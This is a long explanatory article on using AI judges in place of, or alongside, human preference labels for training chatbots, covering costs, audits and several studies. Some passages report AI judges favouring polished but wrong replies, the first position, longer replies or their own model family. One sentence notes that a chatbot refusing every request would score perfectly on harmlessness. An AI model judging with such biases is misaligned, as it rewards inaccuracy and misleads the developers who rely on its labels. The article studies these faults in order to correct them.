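To compare the two kinds of feedback, Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on people's original choices and another on a model judge's choices between the same replies. They did this for summaries of Reddit posts and for helpful and harmless dialogue. Human evaluators then assessed the resulting models, with the model before reinforcement learning as the baseline.

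| Human evaluation | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: wins over baseline | 71% | 73% |
| Summaries: adjusted for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: wins over baseline | 63% | 64% |
| Helpful dialogue: adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Harmless dialogue: replies rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators chose the models trained on AI labels 50 percent of the time for summaries and 52 percent for helpful dialogue. Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. But a chatbot that refused every request would score 100 percent on harmlessness, so the result doesn't show which chatbot handled sensitive questions better.

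This is good evidence that AI labels can replace crowdworkers' labels on these tasks, because the AI and the crowdworkers labeled the same replies and people judged the outcome. It is weaker evidence about expert judgments or today's chatbots. The models trained were the smallest in the PaLM 2 family, and the model that labeled the replies was usually the largest.

Training on both human and AI labels did not help. For summaries, the model trained on both beat the baseline 71 percent of the time, and the model trained on human labels alone beat it 74 percent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Lee and colleagues suggest that it might work better to train on AI feedback first and then on human judgments of the improved model's replies.

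They also tried training without a reward model. The judge gives each new reply a probability for every score from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average score weighted by those probabilities. This reward can't become stale as a reward model's scores do, because the judge scores the current chatbot's replies directly. With a judge of the same size, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to those from ordinary RLAIF 60 percent of the time. For helpful dialogue, the same model served as the judge and the chatbot's starting point, and the trained chatbot still beat that starting point 66 percent of the time. However, the judge has to run on every reply during training.

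### The price of a label

Lee and colleagues estimate that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure uses OpenAI's 2023 price for GPT-4, although PaLM 2 made the labels in the experiments. It covers two readings of an 830-token prompt, each with a 61-token explanation. The human figure uses Google Cloud's price for human labelling, about $0.11 per 50 words, for 304 words. The researchers say that their estimate leaves out the costs of training the human judges, using more expensive experts and setting up the AI labelling. The human figure also looks low, because at $50 an hour, $0.67 pays for 48 seconds of work, less time than most people need to read 304 words.

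The price of running models has since fallen sharply. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) uses a July 2026 price list on which Qwen-3-32B, an open model, cost $0.29 per million tokens read and $0.59 per million written. At those rates, the label that cost $0.06 in 2023 would cost about $0.0006.

For the running example, suppose the judge reads 1,000 tokens and writes 400 for each order of the replies. Each pair then costs about a tenth of a cent, and all 10,000 pairs cost about $11, compared with $156,250 for human judgments. Even at 100 times the price per token, the total would be only about $1,050. At these prices, paying people to write the instructions and check the labels costs more than running the judge.

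How far the latest models rely on such labels is unknown, as Lambert notes.

### Questions with a right answer

Model judges can be poor at detecting mistakes. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at Tencent used GPT-3.5 to compare replies to 18,500 prompts in Chinese and English. People then checked 500 pairs from each main category. The table shows how often the judge's choice was correct, excluding ties.

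| Kind of prompt | Basic AI labels | With answers checked |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Open questions | 78% | 78% |
| Other, such as summaries and reasoning | 57% | 57% |

On multiple-choice questions, the AI judge did no better than a coin toss. Li and colleagues found that it often scored detailed, well-presented replies higher than correct ones. They suggest that it either lacked the knowledge to answer or didn't solve the problem before comparing the replies.

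The remedy was to check the final answers first. The judge compares each reply's answer with a known correct one, and every correct reply automatically beats every wrong one. The judge then compares the reasoning of the correct replies. Pairs of wrong replies have no effect on training. The extra check raised the cost of labelling a prompt's nine replies only from ¥0.32 to ¥0.35, but somebody has to supply the correct answers.

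Human evaluators compared the trained chatbots with the original on 240 prompts and marked each reply as satisfactory or not. The chatbot trained on basic AI labels won 58 percent of its comparisons, but only 58.3 percent of its replies were satisfactory, down from the original's 62.9 percent. The chatbot trained with checked answers won 57 percent and gave satisfactory replies to 65.0 percent of prompts. These differences of 11 fewer and 5 more satisfactory replies would be weak evidence alone, but standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding support them. At one point in training, the average score on these tests had fallen from 47.3 to 39.4 with basic labels and had not changed with checked answers.

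However, better labels did not improve the chatbots' mathematics. Each of the three gave satisfactory answers to a quarter of the mathematics prompts. The remedy seems mainly to have stopped training from rewarding polished mistakes. A win rate would not have revealed the problem, because people often preferred the more detailed replies even as the chatbot became less accurate.

### Spending the same money on either source

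Lee and colleagues compared equal numbers of human and AI labels, while Banerjee and colleagues compared what the same amount of money buys. They assumed a human-labelled pair cost $1.30, based on an earlier Anthropic project. A pair made entirely by AI cost them $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarisation.

| Budget | Human pairs | AI-made helpfulness pairs | AI-made summarisation pairs |
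|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,200 | 20,600 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

An 8-billion-parameter model wrote both the users' messages and the replies, playing a different made-up person each time. Qwen-3-32B then judged each pair of replies 32 times, with the two replies in random order, and the majority verdict determined which was preferred. The researchers used each dataset to train three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained the models to imitate the preferred replies, then trained them on the comparisons with DPO.

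Most of the improvement in helpfulness from AI-made data came within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Further spending brought little, and one model, Olmo-3-7B, got worse. At $1,000, its win rate against a set of reference replies had fallen from 88 to 79 percent, and the share of its replies that stopped in mid-sentence had risen from 5.5 to 17.5 percent. A team could use the share of cut-off replies as an easily measured warning sign.

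Models trained on up to $1,000 of human comparisons from HelpSteer3 stayed close to their starting level. With $13,000 of comparisons, two of the three models overtook their best results from AI-made data. The study's abstract says human data needs a budget roughly two orders of magnitude larger to catch up. The evidence doesn't support an estimate that precise, because the researchers tested no human helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000. If AI-made data peaks at $200 to $400, human data could need from 2.5 to 65 times as much money.

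On summarisation, human data did not match AI-made data at any budget. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 59 percent with $13,000 of human data and 72 percent with AI-made data. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate fell from 41 percent to 20 percent with $300 of human data and returned to its starting level only at $7,800.

Splitting $13,000 between human and AI-made pairs usually gave worse results than spending it all on the better source. Every split spent at least 95 percent of the money on human pairs. But AI-made pairs were so cheap that, for helpfulness, 1 percent of the budget bought about 12,700 of them, while the other 99 percent bought about 9,900 human pairs. For summarisation, 1 percent bought about 6,700 AI-made pairs.

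The human datasets also differed greatly in quality. Training on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) made all three models worse. SHP consists of Reddit comments and counts a comment as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one on the same post. Banerjee and colleagues blame the scores, which also reflect humor and visibility, and the difference between forum comments and a chatbot's replies. Lee and colleagues had also tried SHP and found no meaningful improvement with either human or AI labels. Since replacing the labels didn't help, the comments are probably part of the problem.

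### The judge behind the win rates

The fixed-budget study calculated win rates by having another AI model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, compare each trained model's reply with the one people had preferred in the original dataset. This method could favour AI-made data, because the judge might prefer the same kinds of replies as the model that labelled the training data.

As precautions, Banerjee and colleagues used two AI judges from different companies, and two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task themselves. The two researchers agreed with gpt-oss-20b on 72 and 76 percent of the helpfulness comparisons and with each other on 80 percent. For summaries, they agreed with it on 66 and 78 percent and with each other on only 60 percent. With 50 items, each figure could be off by 11 to 14 points. Overall agreement rates also don't show whether the judge's mistakes favoured one kind of training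 data. Mistakes that were equally common for both kinds would make the gap look smaller than it is, while mistakes that mostly favoured models trained on AI-made data could account for part of it.

Length is unlikely to explain the helpfulness result. Models trained on AI-made data wrote shorter replies, averaging 82 tokens compared with 288 for HelpSteer3, so a judge biased towards long replies would have favoured the human data. For summaries, the judge's instructions required the winner to be brief. Models trained on AI-made data averaged 92 tokens and those trained on human data averaged 213, so the instructions may have helped the AI-made data.

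A bigger limitation is that the human and AI-made datasets contained different conversations and replies as well as different labels, so the study can't separate the effect of the labels from the rest. The models also first learned by copying the replies, and a model that has never been trained to chat gains much more from 9,800 decent examples than from 76, whoever judged them. The experiments of Lee and colleagues are more useful to a team that already has a good chatbot and wants to know whether humans or an AI should judge its replies.

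### Order, length and family resemblance

AI judges still often favour a reply because of its position. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) by having them compare replies in both orders. In 55.4 percent of cases, swapping the replies changed the winner. Random mistakes can't explain this, because a judge that picked reply A with probability p regardless of order would contradict itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50 percent. The problem varies widely between judges, as the largest PaLM 2 model favoured the same position in both orders only 18 percent of the time.

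Averaging the judgments from both orders removes the bias, but every pair whose judgment reverses becomes a tie. At a reversal rate of 55.4 percent, a team needs about 22,400 pairs to get 10,000 with a clear winner. The extra judgments cost little, but losing the tied pairs may matter more, because close comparisons are probably the most likely to reverse.

Newer judges have similar faults. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve judges, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,205 pairs of replies in seven languages. The judges tended to favour the first reply, and ten of them chose the longer reply more often than people did. Asking the judges for reasons did not reliably improve their agreement with people, and a judge could give reasons that fitted its verdict even when people had reached the opposite one. A majority vote of several judges did no better than the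 best single judge.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 68.8 percent across five criteria. A judge that always gave the most common answer would have scored 66.0 percent, mainly because people called 95 percent of the safety comparisons ties. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether a judge can recognise the unsafe reply when there is one.

Judges may also favour replies from related models. This is hard to measure, because a judge from a strong family might prefer that family's replies because they are better. To account for this, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same family. Qwen's replies, for example, received 62.0 percent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the others. Across the four families, the average advantage was 6.7 percentage points. Replies were also more predictable to judges from the same family, which accounted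 statistically for more than half of the effect.

Mikhailov and colleagues found favouritism in nine of the twelve related pairs of judge and chatbot they examined. Some apparent favouritism may still be ordinary error, because a model that gets a hard problem wrong may also miss the mistake in its own answer. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes comparing how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counting only the excess as self-preference.

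For training, favouritism matters most when the two replies come from different models. Li and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-3.5 choose among replies from several models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. When both replies come from the team's own chatbot, neither has a family advantage, although the judge may still prefer the one that reads more like its own writing. Judges also differ in whether they favour longer replies. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), three of four judges did and the fourth, Skywork, did not.

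### Whose preferences a model judge repeats

A common objection to AI feedback is that it passes on the views of whoever trained the judge. Most chatbots used as judges learned from human comparisons, so a team that uses one gets the preferences of people it did not choose and knows little about. Lee and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning could then amplify the judge's biases. They recommend treating the judgments of carefully trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment.

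More AI labels do not correct a judge's bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the judge's probability of preferring a reply and people's. Suppose 58 percent of people prefer X to Y, but the judge prefers X only 40 percent of the time. A reward model trained on a million of the judge's labels will learn the 40 percent figure very precisely, and a chatbot trained with that reward model will favour Y.

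Using several AI models is also a poor substitute for recruiting varied people. In the comparisons of research ideas described earlier, two AI models agreed with each other far more often than people did.

A model judge's own views matter less when the developer has already decided what a good reply is, and human judges bring their own views too. A team can also give a model judge new instructions in minutes and have it rejudge every old pair of replies, while retraining 40 people would take longer. But a model can only apply preferences that someone has described or that it has already learned, so developers can't use it to discover, for example, that older users dislike a new style of reply.

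### The work that remains for people

Cao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable Automated Alignment of LLMs*, argue that cost is only one reason to replace human judgments. Another is that as models surpass people at more tasks, fewer people can tell which of two replies is better. Cao and colleagues still consider human oversight crucial, and they describe the aim as minimising human involvement. Their argument also implies that model judges are hard to check, because people who can't compare two replies can't easily tell whether the judge compared them correctly.

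People still have to write the principles, rubrics and correct answers, and decide what to do when two principles conflict. For example, a rule against giving false hope and a rule to be encouraging may favour different replies to a tenant who is likely to lose in court.

People also have to choose the prompts, or at least check them. Banerjee and colleagues had a model invent users' messages, and it kept using a few stock openings whatever person it was supposed to be. Their filters for repetition, length and other faults removed about half of what it wrote. Real users' questions would probably have been more varied.

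New kinds of cases also need people. If a country changes its deadline for returning deposits, an AI judge trained before the change may prefer a reply that gives the old deadline. Someone has to notice, correct the instructions and find the labels that the old rule affected. New kinds of requests can need people even when no facts have changed. Before a model can judge how well a chatbot negotiates with a user's landlord, for example, the developer has to decide how hard the chatbot should bargain and what it may reveal.

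## Dividing the work between people and models

A team that uses a model judge can still ask people to label the pairs of replies the judge is most likely to get wrong. The judge labels every pair, and the team uses a selection rule to pick a small share for people to label. The team replaces the judge's labels on those pairs with the human labels and retrains the reward model on the corrected set. It repeats these steps until another batch of human labels adds little.

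### Sending people the uncertain cases

The simplest rule is to send people the items on which the model has low confidence. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this rule at Google DeepMind on the task of deciding whether each of 1,918 sentences from Gemini's replies was accurate. An AI model searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times, and its confidence was the share of verdicts that matched the most common one. Several crowdworkers also judged each sentence.

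| Who decided | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 with lowest confidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with crowdworkers deciding the 280 | 89.3% | 71.3% |

The AI was more accurate overall, but people did better on the sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower. The researchers chose that cutoff using the same sentences they tested it on, so the gain of 1.6 points may be smaller on new ones.

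A team can also set the cutoff by cost. Asking people is worthwhile if

(model's chance of error − people's chance of error) × cost of a wrong label > cost of asking

Suppose a wrong label costs the team $60, asking people costs $15.63, and their majority is wrong 8 percent of the time. The team should then ask people whenever the model's chance of error is above 34 percent. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) applies a cost-based cutoff to content moderation, using a second model to estimate when the first is wrong. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), a system for labelling e-commerce data, adds a cheaper step before human review, in which the model reasons at greater length. Few chatbot teams know what a wrong label costs them, so most would have to decide how many human labels they can afford and start with the pairs the model is least certain about.

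### How RLTHF finds likely errors

A model can be confident and wrong, so another approach is to look for labels that don't fit the rest of the data. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, call their version reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. It works as follows:

1. A general-purpose model, such as GPT-4o, labels every pair from a description of the task and of what makes a good reply.
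2. The researchers train a reward model on those labels and use it to score the same pairs.
3. For each pair, they subtract the rejected reply's score from the preferred reply's score. They then rank the pairs from the largest gap to the smallest.
4. They find two bends in the resulting curve. Labels before the upper bend (the "elbow") are mostly right, while those after the lower bend (the "knee") are much less reliable.
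5. They automatically reverse the labels with the most negative gaps, and people judge the pairs that come next.
6. They train a new reward model on the human labels and the more reliable AI labels, rank the pairs again and repeat.

Suppose the AI usually picks replies that say a deadline depends on where the user lives, but in one case it picked a reply that gave 14 days as a universal rule. A reward model trained on all the labels learns the usual pattern and scores that reply lower than the other, so the gap is negative. A gap near zero means the reward model does not clearly favor either reply. If the elbow is at a gap of 2 points, the researchers reverse every label with a gap below −2 without asking anyone.

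The researchers make two adjustments to keep the many AI labels from outweighing the few human ones. They repeat each human label four times in the training data ("amplification") and leave out AI labels close to the knee ("back-off"). To concentrate the human effort, they run the whole process on a random quarter of the dataset and have the final reward model label the rest.

On Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless replies, accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7 to 89.6 percent with human labels for 6 percent of the full dataset. On OpenAI's comparisons of Reddit summaries, it rose from 78.8 to 88.0 percent with human labels for 7 percent. The researchers worked on only a quarter of each dataset, so they used human labels for about 24 percent of the pairs in the first quarter-sized sample and 28 percent in the second.

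The same number of randomly chosen human labels raised accuracy on Anthropic's data by only about 1 point. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of the selection rule, because the description of the random baseline doesn't mention amplification or back-off. Another experiment on Anthropic's data, starting with labels from the weaker GPT-4o mini, shows how much these adjustments matter.

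| Cycle | No human labels | Human labels, no amplification or back-off | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 1 | 75.1% | 75.1% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 76.0% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 73.5% | 75.3% | 84.7% |
| 4 | 74.8% | 75.0% | 87.6% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 75.8% | 87.7% |

Selected human labels alone produced almost no improvement. A fairer test of the selection rule would give randomly chosen labels the same amplification and back-off. The results also suggest stopping after the fourth cycle, since the fifth used as many human labels but added only 0.1 points. Collecting labels over several cycles was up to 4.2 points better than collecting them all at once, but the researchers saw no clear benefit from very small batches and recommend about two batches.

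### What the accuracy figures measure

The researchers took the "human" answers in these experiments from existing datasets instead of asking people to judge replies. They first trained a reward model on all the original human labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25 percent of Anthropic's labels and 20 percent of OpenAI's. They treated the resulting labels as the truth in every experiment.

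The 89.6 percent accuracy therefore measures agreement with a set of answers in which a model's choices had replaced people's a quarter of the time. Human judges would rarely agree as often as 89.6 percent of the time. Anthropic's crowdworkers agreed with its researchers on about 63 percent of comparisons, and new annotators later matched the original choices 59 percent of the time.

The researchers defend the change because the altered labels trained better chatbots. In comparisons judged by an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chatbot trained on the altered labels for Anthropic's data beat its starting model 55.7 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for one trained on the original labels. The figure was 58.1 percent with RLTHF's labels and 49.2 percent with GPT-4o's labels alone. The results suggest that many of the reversed labels had been mistakes, but some may have come from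 people who wanted a different kind of reply. Labels that one reward model has altered are also easier for another to predict.

In a real programme, the corrections would contain errors too. A majority of three judges who are each right 83 percent of the time would get about 54 of 700 pairs wrong, and amplification would repeat each error four times.

### Choosing the most informative comparisons

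Active learning means choosing which examples to label according to how much a model can learn from them. One common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the pairs for which the reward model's predicted probability that people will prefer the first response is closest to 0.5. If that probability is 0.95 for one pair and 0.52 for another, the team asks people to label the second pair.

The reward model may be uncertain only because the two replies are nearly identical, in which case the answer won't teach it much. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, therefore select pairs by Fisher information, which measures how precisely a set of answers would pin down the reward model's weights. If the reward model had only one feature, such as how cautious a reply is, a single comparison would provide

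information = p × (1 − p) × (difference between the replies)²

Two replies that differ by 0.1 in caution, with p at 0.5, provide 0.0025 units of information. Replies that differ by 2, with p at 0.8, provide 0.64 units, or 256 times as much. But a real reward model has many features, and a hundred pairs that differ only in caution would give no information about the others. The researchers' preferred rule, D-optimal design, therefore scores a whole batch of pairs together. The score is the determinant of a matrix of information about all the features, which is high only if the batch covers many kinds of difference.

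Shen and colleagues compared eight methods for choosing which pairs of replies to label, using Anthropic's prompts and replies from three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. D-optimal design and a variant that accounts for pairs already labelled gave the best and most stable results. With these two methods, smaller batches and more frequent retraining also helped. However, all the labels came from existing reward models, not people. People disagree most about close pairs, so uncertainty sampling in particular could spend much of a human labelling budget on them.

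Later studies disagree about whether selecting pairs is worth the effort. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested selection methods on the choices recorded in Anthropic's dataset. D-optimal design did well early and then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. A rule that combined the two did better than either. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that actively chosen pairs produced stronger reward models than pairs chosen by fixed rules, but it leaves collecting human judgments to future work.

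*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no advantage in selecting pairs over choosing them at random during online training with DPO. The selection method chose the prompts on which the chatbot was least certain what to write, then the pairs of replies with the largest difference in the chatbot's implied rewards. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection. The paper suggests that a chatbot's fresh replies are varied enough for it to learn just as well from a random sample. Selection did protect one weak model, Gemma-2B, from losing general ability in some runs. AI models provided the labels, and the largest chatbot had 7 billion parameters. The extra computing would matter less to a team paying several dollars for each human judgment, but selection would still need to bring some benefit.

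*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used real crowdworkers' choices in one test, and no active method beat random selection. The choices concerned simulated control tasks, and every method learned them poorly, so this is weak evidence about chatbots, but it is a reason to doubt that gains measured with simulated judges will carry over to people. A team can check by choosing half of its first batch at random and half with the active method, then comparing what the reward model learns from each.

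### Human and AI labels for hate speech

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI labels more directly, by using them to train small classifiers to recognise hostility towards immigrants. The researchers collected German comments from political parties' TikTok accounts and used an AI filter to find 25,974 about immigration. They measured each classifier's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. One classifier scored 0.726 when trained on 3,800 human labels costing $316, and 0.771 when trained on about 24,800 GPT-5.2 labels costing $28. GPT-5.2's labels also gave higher scores with two of the other three classifiers. None of the four active-learning methods tested was reliably better than choosing comments at random. The researchers attribute this partly to the filter, which had already removed irrelevant comments.

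The wording of the task made a large difference. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2 percent of the comments hostile when asked a single broad question, but 21.8 percent when asked separately whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and whether it portrayed them negatively. The second figure is close to the 21.7 percent that people found in the test set. The researchers had introduced the two questions because people disagreed so much about the single one. A chatbot team could also split its question, asking which reply has fewer factual errors and which is clearer instead of only which is better.

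Training on AI labels also made the classifiers more confident when they were wrong. If people reviewed every comment on which a classifier's confidence was 90 percent or lower, they would see 86 to 98 percent of the errors of classifiers trained on human labels. For classifiers trained on labels from Qwen3.5, an open model, they would see only 61 to 79 percent. A reward model trained on AI labels could have the same problem, so a confidence cutoff that worked with human labels may not be safe after a switch to AI labels.

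The cost comparison is harder to apply to chatbots. The researchers had a written definition of hostility towards immigrants, and most comments were short enough that a person could label one for about 8 cents. No such definition determines whether users prefer a blunt or a gentle reply. Even for hate speech, the researchers relied on human labels for the 1,200 comments they used for tuning and testing.

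### AI assistance for human judges

When a person judges a pair, a model can still help by pointing out possible faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. Contractors inserted bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described them, so the researchers knew what CriticGPT should find. CriticGPT caught more of these bugs than experienced contractors, who typically spent 50 minutes on a review. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than those working alone, and reported fewer imaginary or trivial bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

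The researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, a second contractor who read the criticism lowered the rating substantially 24 percent of the time. When contractors rechecked flawless answers without any criticism, they lowered the rating that much only 6 percent of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a fault. The researchers didn't test whether the extra criticism led to a better chatbot, and they warn that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

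People may also defer to a model that is wrong. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on sentences where their AI had low confidence. When people saw only the AI's search results and quotations from web pages, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent on sentences it had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, their accuracy rose from 61.5 to 64.0 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts, their accuracy reached 86 percent where it was right but was lower than without help where it was wrong. For the question about the landlord, showing the judge the relevant law would therefore be safer than showing a note that says reply B is wrong.

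Combining quoted evidence with the confidence rule raised overall accuracy from 89.3 to 91.3 percent. Practice may explain part of this gain, since judges from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later experiment with more practised judges, the confidence rule reached 90.3 percent accuracy when the judges worked without help. Quoted evidence no longer improved the judges' accuracy, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A team should therefore retest its AI assistant as its judges gain experience.

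Assistance may not save time either. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites earlier research in which seeing AI labels made people more confident and drew them towards the AI's answers without making them faster. It proposes sending people the items on which independent models disagree and showing them both answers. However, when Jain and colleagues showed people arguments for two opposing verdicts, accuracy did not improve.

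Another option is to let people judge first. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), five AI models rechecked texts in which annotators had found no conflict with the relevant values. If at least four models found a conflict, the text went back to the annotators with the models' comments. The models therefore can't influence the first judgment, although annotators may still defer to them on the second.

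### The mixed budget

In the running example, a model judge can label all 10,000 pairs for $600, using Lee and colleagues' 2023 estimate of $0.06 per label. Having people judge 700 of those pairs at $15.63 each costs about $10,940. The total is about $11,540, which is 93 percent less than the $156,250 it would cost to have people label every pair. At 2026 prices, the AI labels would cost almost nothing, so nearly all the money would go to human labels.

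The calculation assumes that the selected pairs are as easy to judge as the rest, but a rule that selects pairs for uncertainty or likely errors will tend to pick harder ones.

| The 700 human-judged pairs | Cost per usable pair | Total with AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the average pair | $15.63 | $11,540 |
| 10 minutes per judgment instead of 5 | $31.25 | $22,480 |
| 10 minutes, and 50 percent kept instead of 80 | $50.00 | $35,600 |
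| 10 minutes, judged by psychiatrists at $350 an hour | $218.75 | $153,730 |

If every selected pair needs a psychiatrist, the saving almost disappears, although labelling all 10,000 pairs that way would cost about $2.2 million.

The saving also leaves out overheads. Six mixed rounds would cost about $69,000. The team would need only about 11 judges working 20 hours for each round, and preparing them would cost about $6,800. But it would still need its two staff members, at $150,000, who would also have to check the model judge's work. The total would be about $226,000, compared with $1.12 million for human labels throughout. That is a saving of 80 percent, not counting the cost of retraining the reward model after each batch or keeping judges available while it trains.

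The figure of 700 pairs is also optimistic because it applies RLTHF's 7 percent to a much smaller dataset. The experiments used roughly 9,700 human labels for Anthropic's dataset of about 161,000 comparisons and 6,500 for OpenAI's dataset of about 93,000. The results may depend on the number of human labels rather than their share of the dataset. If so, a team with 10,000 pairs would have to buy human labels for most of them to get similar results.

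### Errors that selection misses

A confidence rule sends people only the items on which the model's confidence is below a cutoff, so they never see the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The accuracies that Jain and colleagues report imply that their AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the cutoff. More than half of its mistakes would therefore have gone unreviewed.

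RLTHF can miss consistent mistakes for a different reason. If GPT-4o always preferred replies that gave 14 days as a universal deadline, the reward model would learn to score those replies highly. The wrong labels would then have large positive gaps and look like the most reliable in the dataset. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have people check a few labels from this region, but these are less than 0.1 percent of the dataset, or fewer than 10 pairs in the running example. Even 10 pairs would have only an 18 percent chance of including a mistake that affects 2 percent of pairs. Looking for disagreement between several models can help, but not with mistakes they all share.

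Selection also leaves the judges with mostly difficult pairs, so they take longer and agree less, even if their standards haven't changed. A team that compares their agreement rate with an earlier round's could wrongly conclude that the judges have become careless. The team should compare agreement on pairs of similar difficulty.

Dividing the work this way can also miss minority views. If a model judge confidently prefers a style that most people like but older users don't, no older person gets to judge that pair. RLTHF can even erase a minority's preferences, because it automatically reverses labels that conflict strongly with the main pattern.

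Having people judge a random sample as well as the selected pairs remedies all of these problems. *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) does this for data from clinical trials, sending experts both the low-confidence items and a random sample of the rest. In the running example, judging 300 random pairs would add $4,690, bringing the total for a round to about $16,230. The sample would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one example of an error that affects 1 percent of pairs, though the judges would still have to recognise it.

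With three judges per pair, the random sample provides 900 judgments. If a tenth of them come from older people, the team can estimate that group's rate of agreement with the model to within about 10 percentage points, provided enough different people took part. The team should mix the random pairs with the selected ones so that judges don't expect every pair to be difficult, and hide the model's verdicts so that judges don't simply accept them. If the sample turns up several wrong labels about deadlines, the team can search the other pairs for replies that mention deadlines and send those pairs to people too.

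## Checking automated judgments against people

A team can use a random sample of human judgments as an audit set to measure how often the model judge is wrong. The team has to keep the audit set out of training, because a reward model would look more accurate than it is on items it had learned from.

Suppose each audit item is one reply that three people mark as good or bad, and each usable item costs $15.63, as in the running example. The methods below also work for comparisons if "good" means that people prefer the new chatbot's reply to the old one's.

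### Building and renewing an audit set

The items people judge should be a random sample of the current chatbot's conversations. A team can sample important categories more heavily if it then weights each category's result by its share of all conversations. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations concern mental health. People judge 100 of these and find 60 percent of the replies good, then judge 190 of the other 9,500 and find 80 percent good. Pooling the 290 items gives 73 percent, but weighting the two categories correctly gives 79 percent.

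*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a random audit works even if nobody understands how the judge makes its mistakes. However, every item needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. Pairs that the team chose because the judge seemed uncertain therefore don't belong in the audit set unless the team knows each pair's chance of selection.

About 100 items are enough to estimate a category's share of good replies to within 10 percentage points. Ten categories would take 1,000 items and cost $15,630, a tenth of the price of a round. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting by having people rate a simple sample organised by the automated judge's scores, for example with some items from each score range. More elaborate methods should then be used only if their benefits justify their full cost.

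The team should keep each person's answer, because a model judge's agreement with people means little unless the team also knows how much people agree with each other. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the best judge had a kappa of 0.753 on one dataset, below the 0.920 that people reached. On another, the best judge's kappa was lower, at 0.620, but above people's 0.562. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that the 36 studies with human validators used a median of three, too few for a stable estimate of reliability.

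An audit set also needs new items as the chatbot changes. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a team that had people label about 300 new items a week, with extra weight on recently added titles. The team measured how well the automated judge and each human rater agreed with the raters' majority verdict. The judge passed if its agreement fell within the range of the human raters' agreement, and it did so every week of a large online trial.

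That test can be unfair to the model, because each rater's own vote counts toward the majority. If three raters are each right 83 percent of the time, each will match their majority 86 percent of the time, but an equally accurate model will match it only 78 percent. Comparing the model and the rater with the other raters' answers avoids this problem. The team also added its weekly samples to the data for training and validating the judge, so it needed new items for each later test.

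A second, fixed set of items, which *Who Drifted* (2026) calls an anchor set, helps explain changes in the scores. Its replies and human labels never change, so if the judge's scores on it change, the judge must have changed. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends rerunning such a set whenever the model version, provider or settings change, and pausing or going back to the old version if reliability drops. The fixed set can't show how the judge handles new kinds of replies, so a team needs both sets.

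### Correcting the judge's result

Suppose the audit shows that the judge accepts 85 percent of good replies and 25 percent of bad ones. If a share g of all replies is good, the judge will accept

acceptance rate = 0.85 × g + 0.25 × (1 − g)

If it accepts 60 percent of replies, solving for g gives

g = (0.60 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.58

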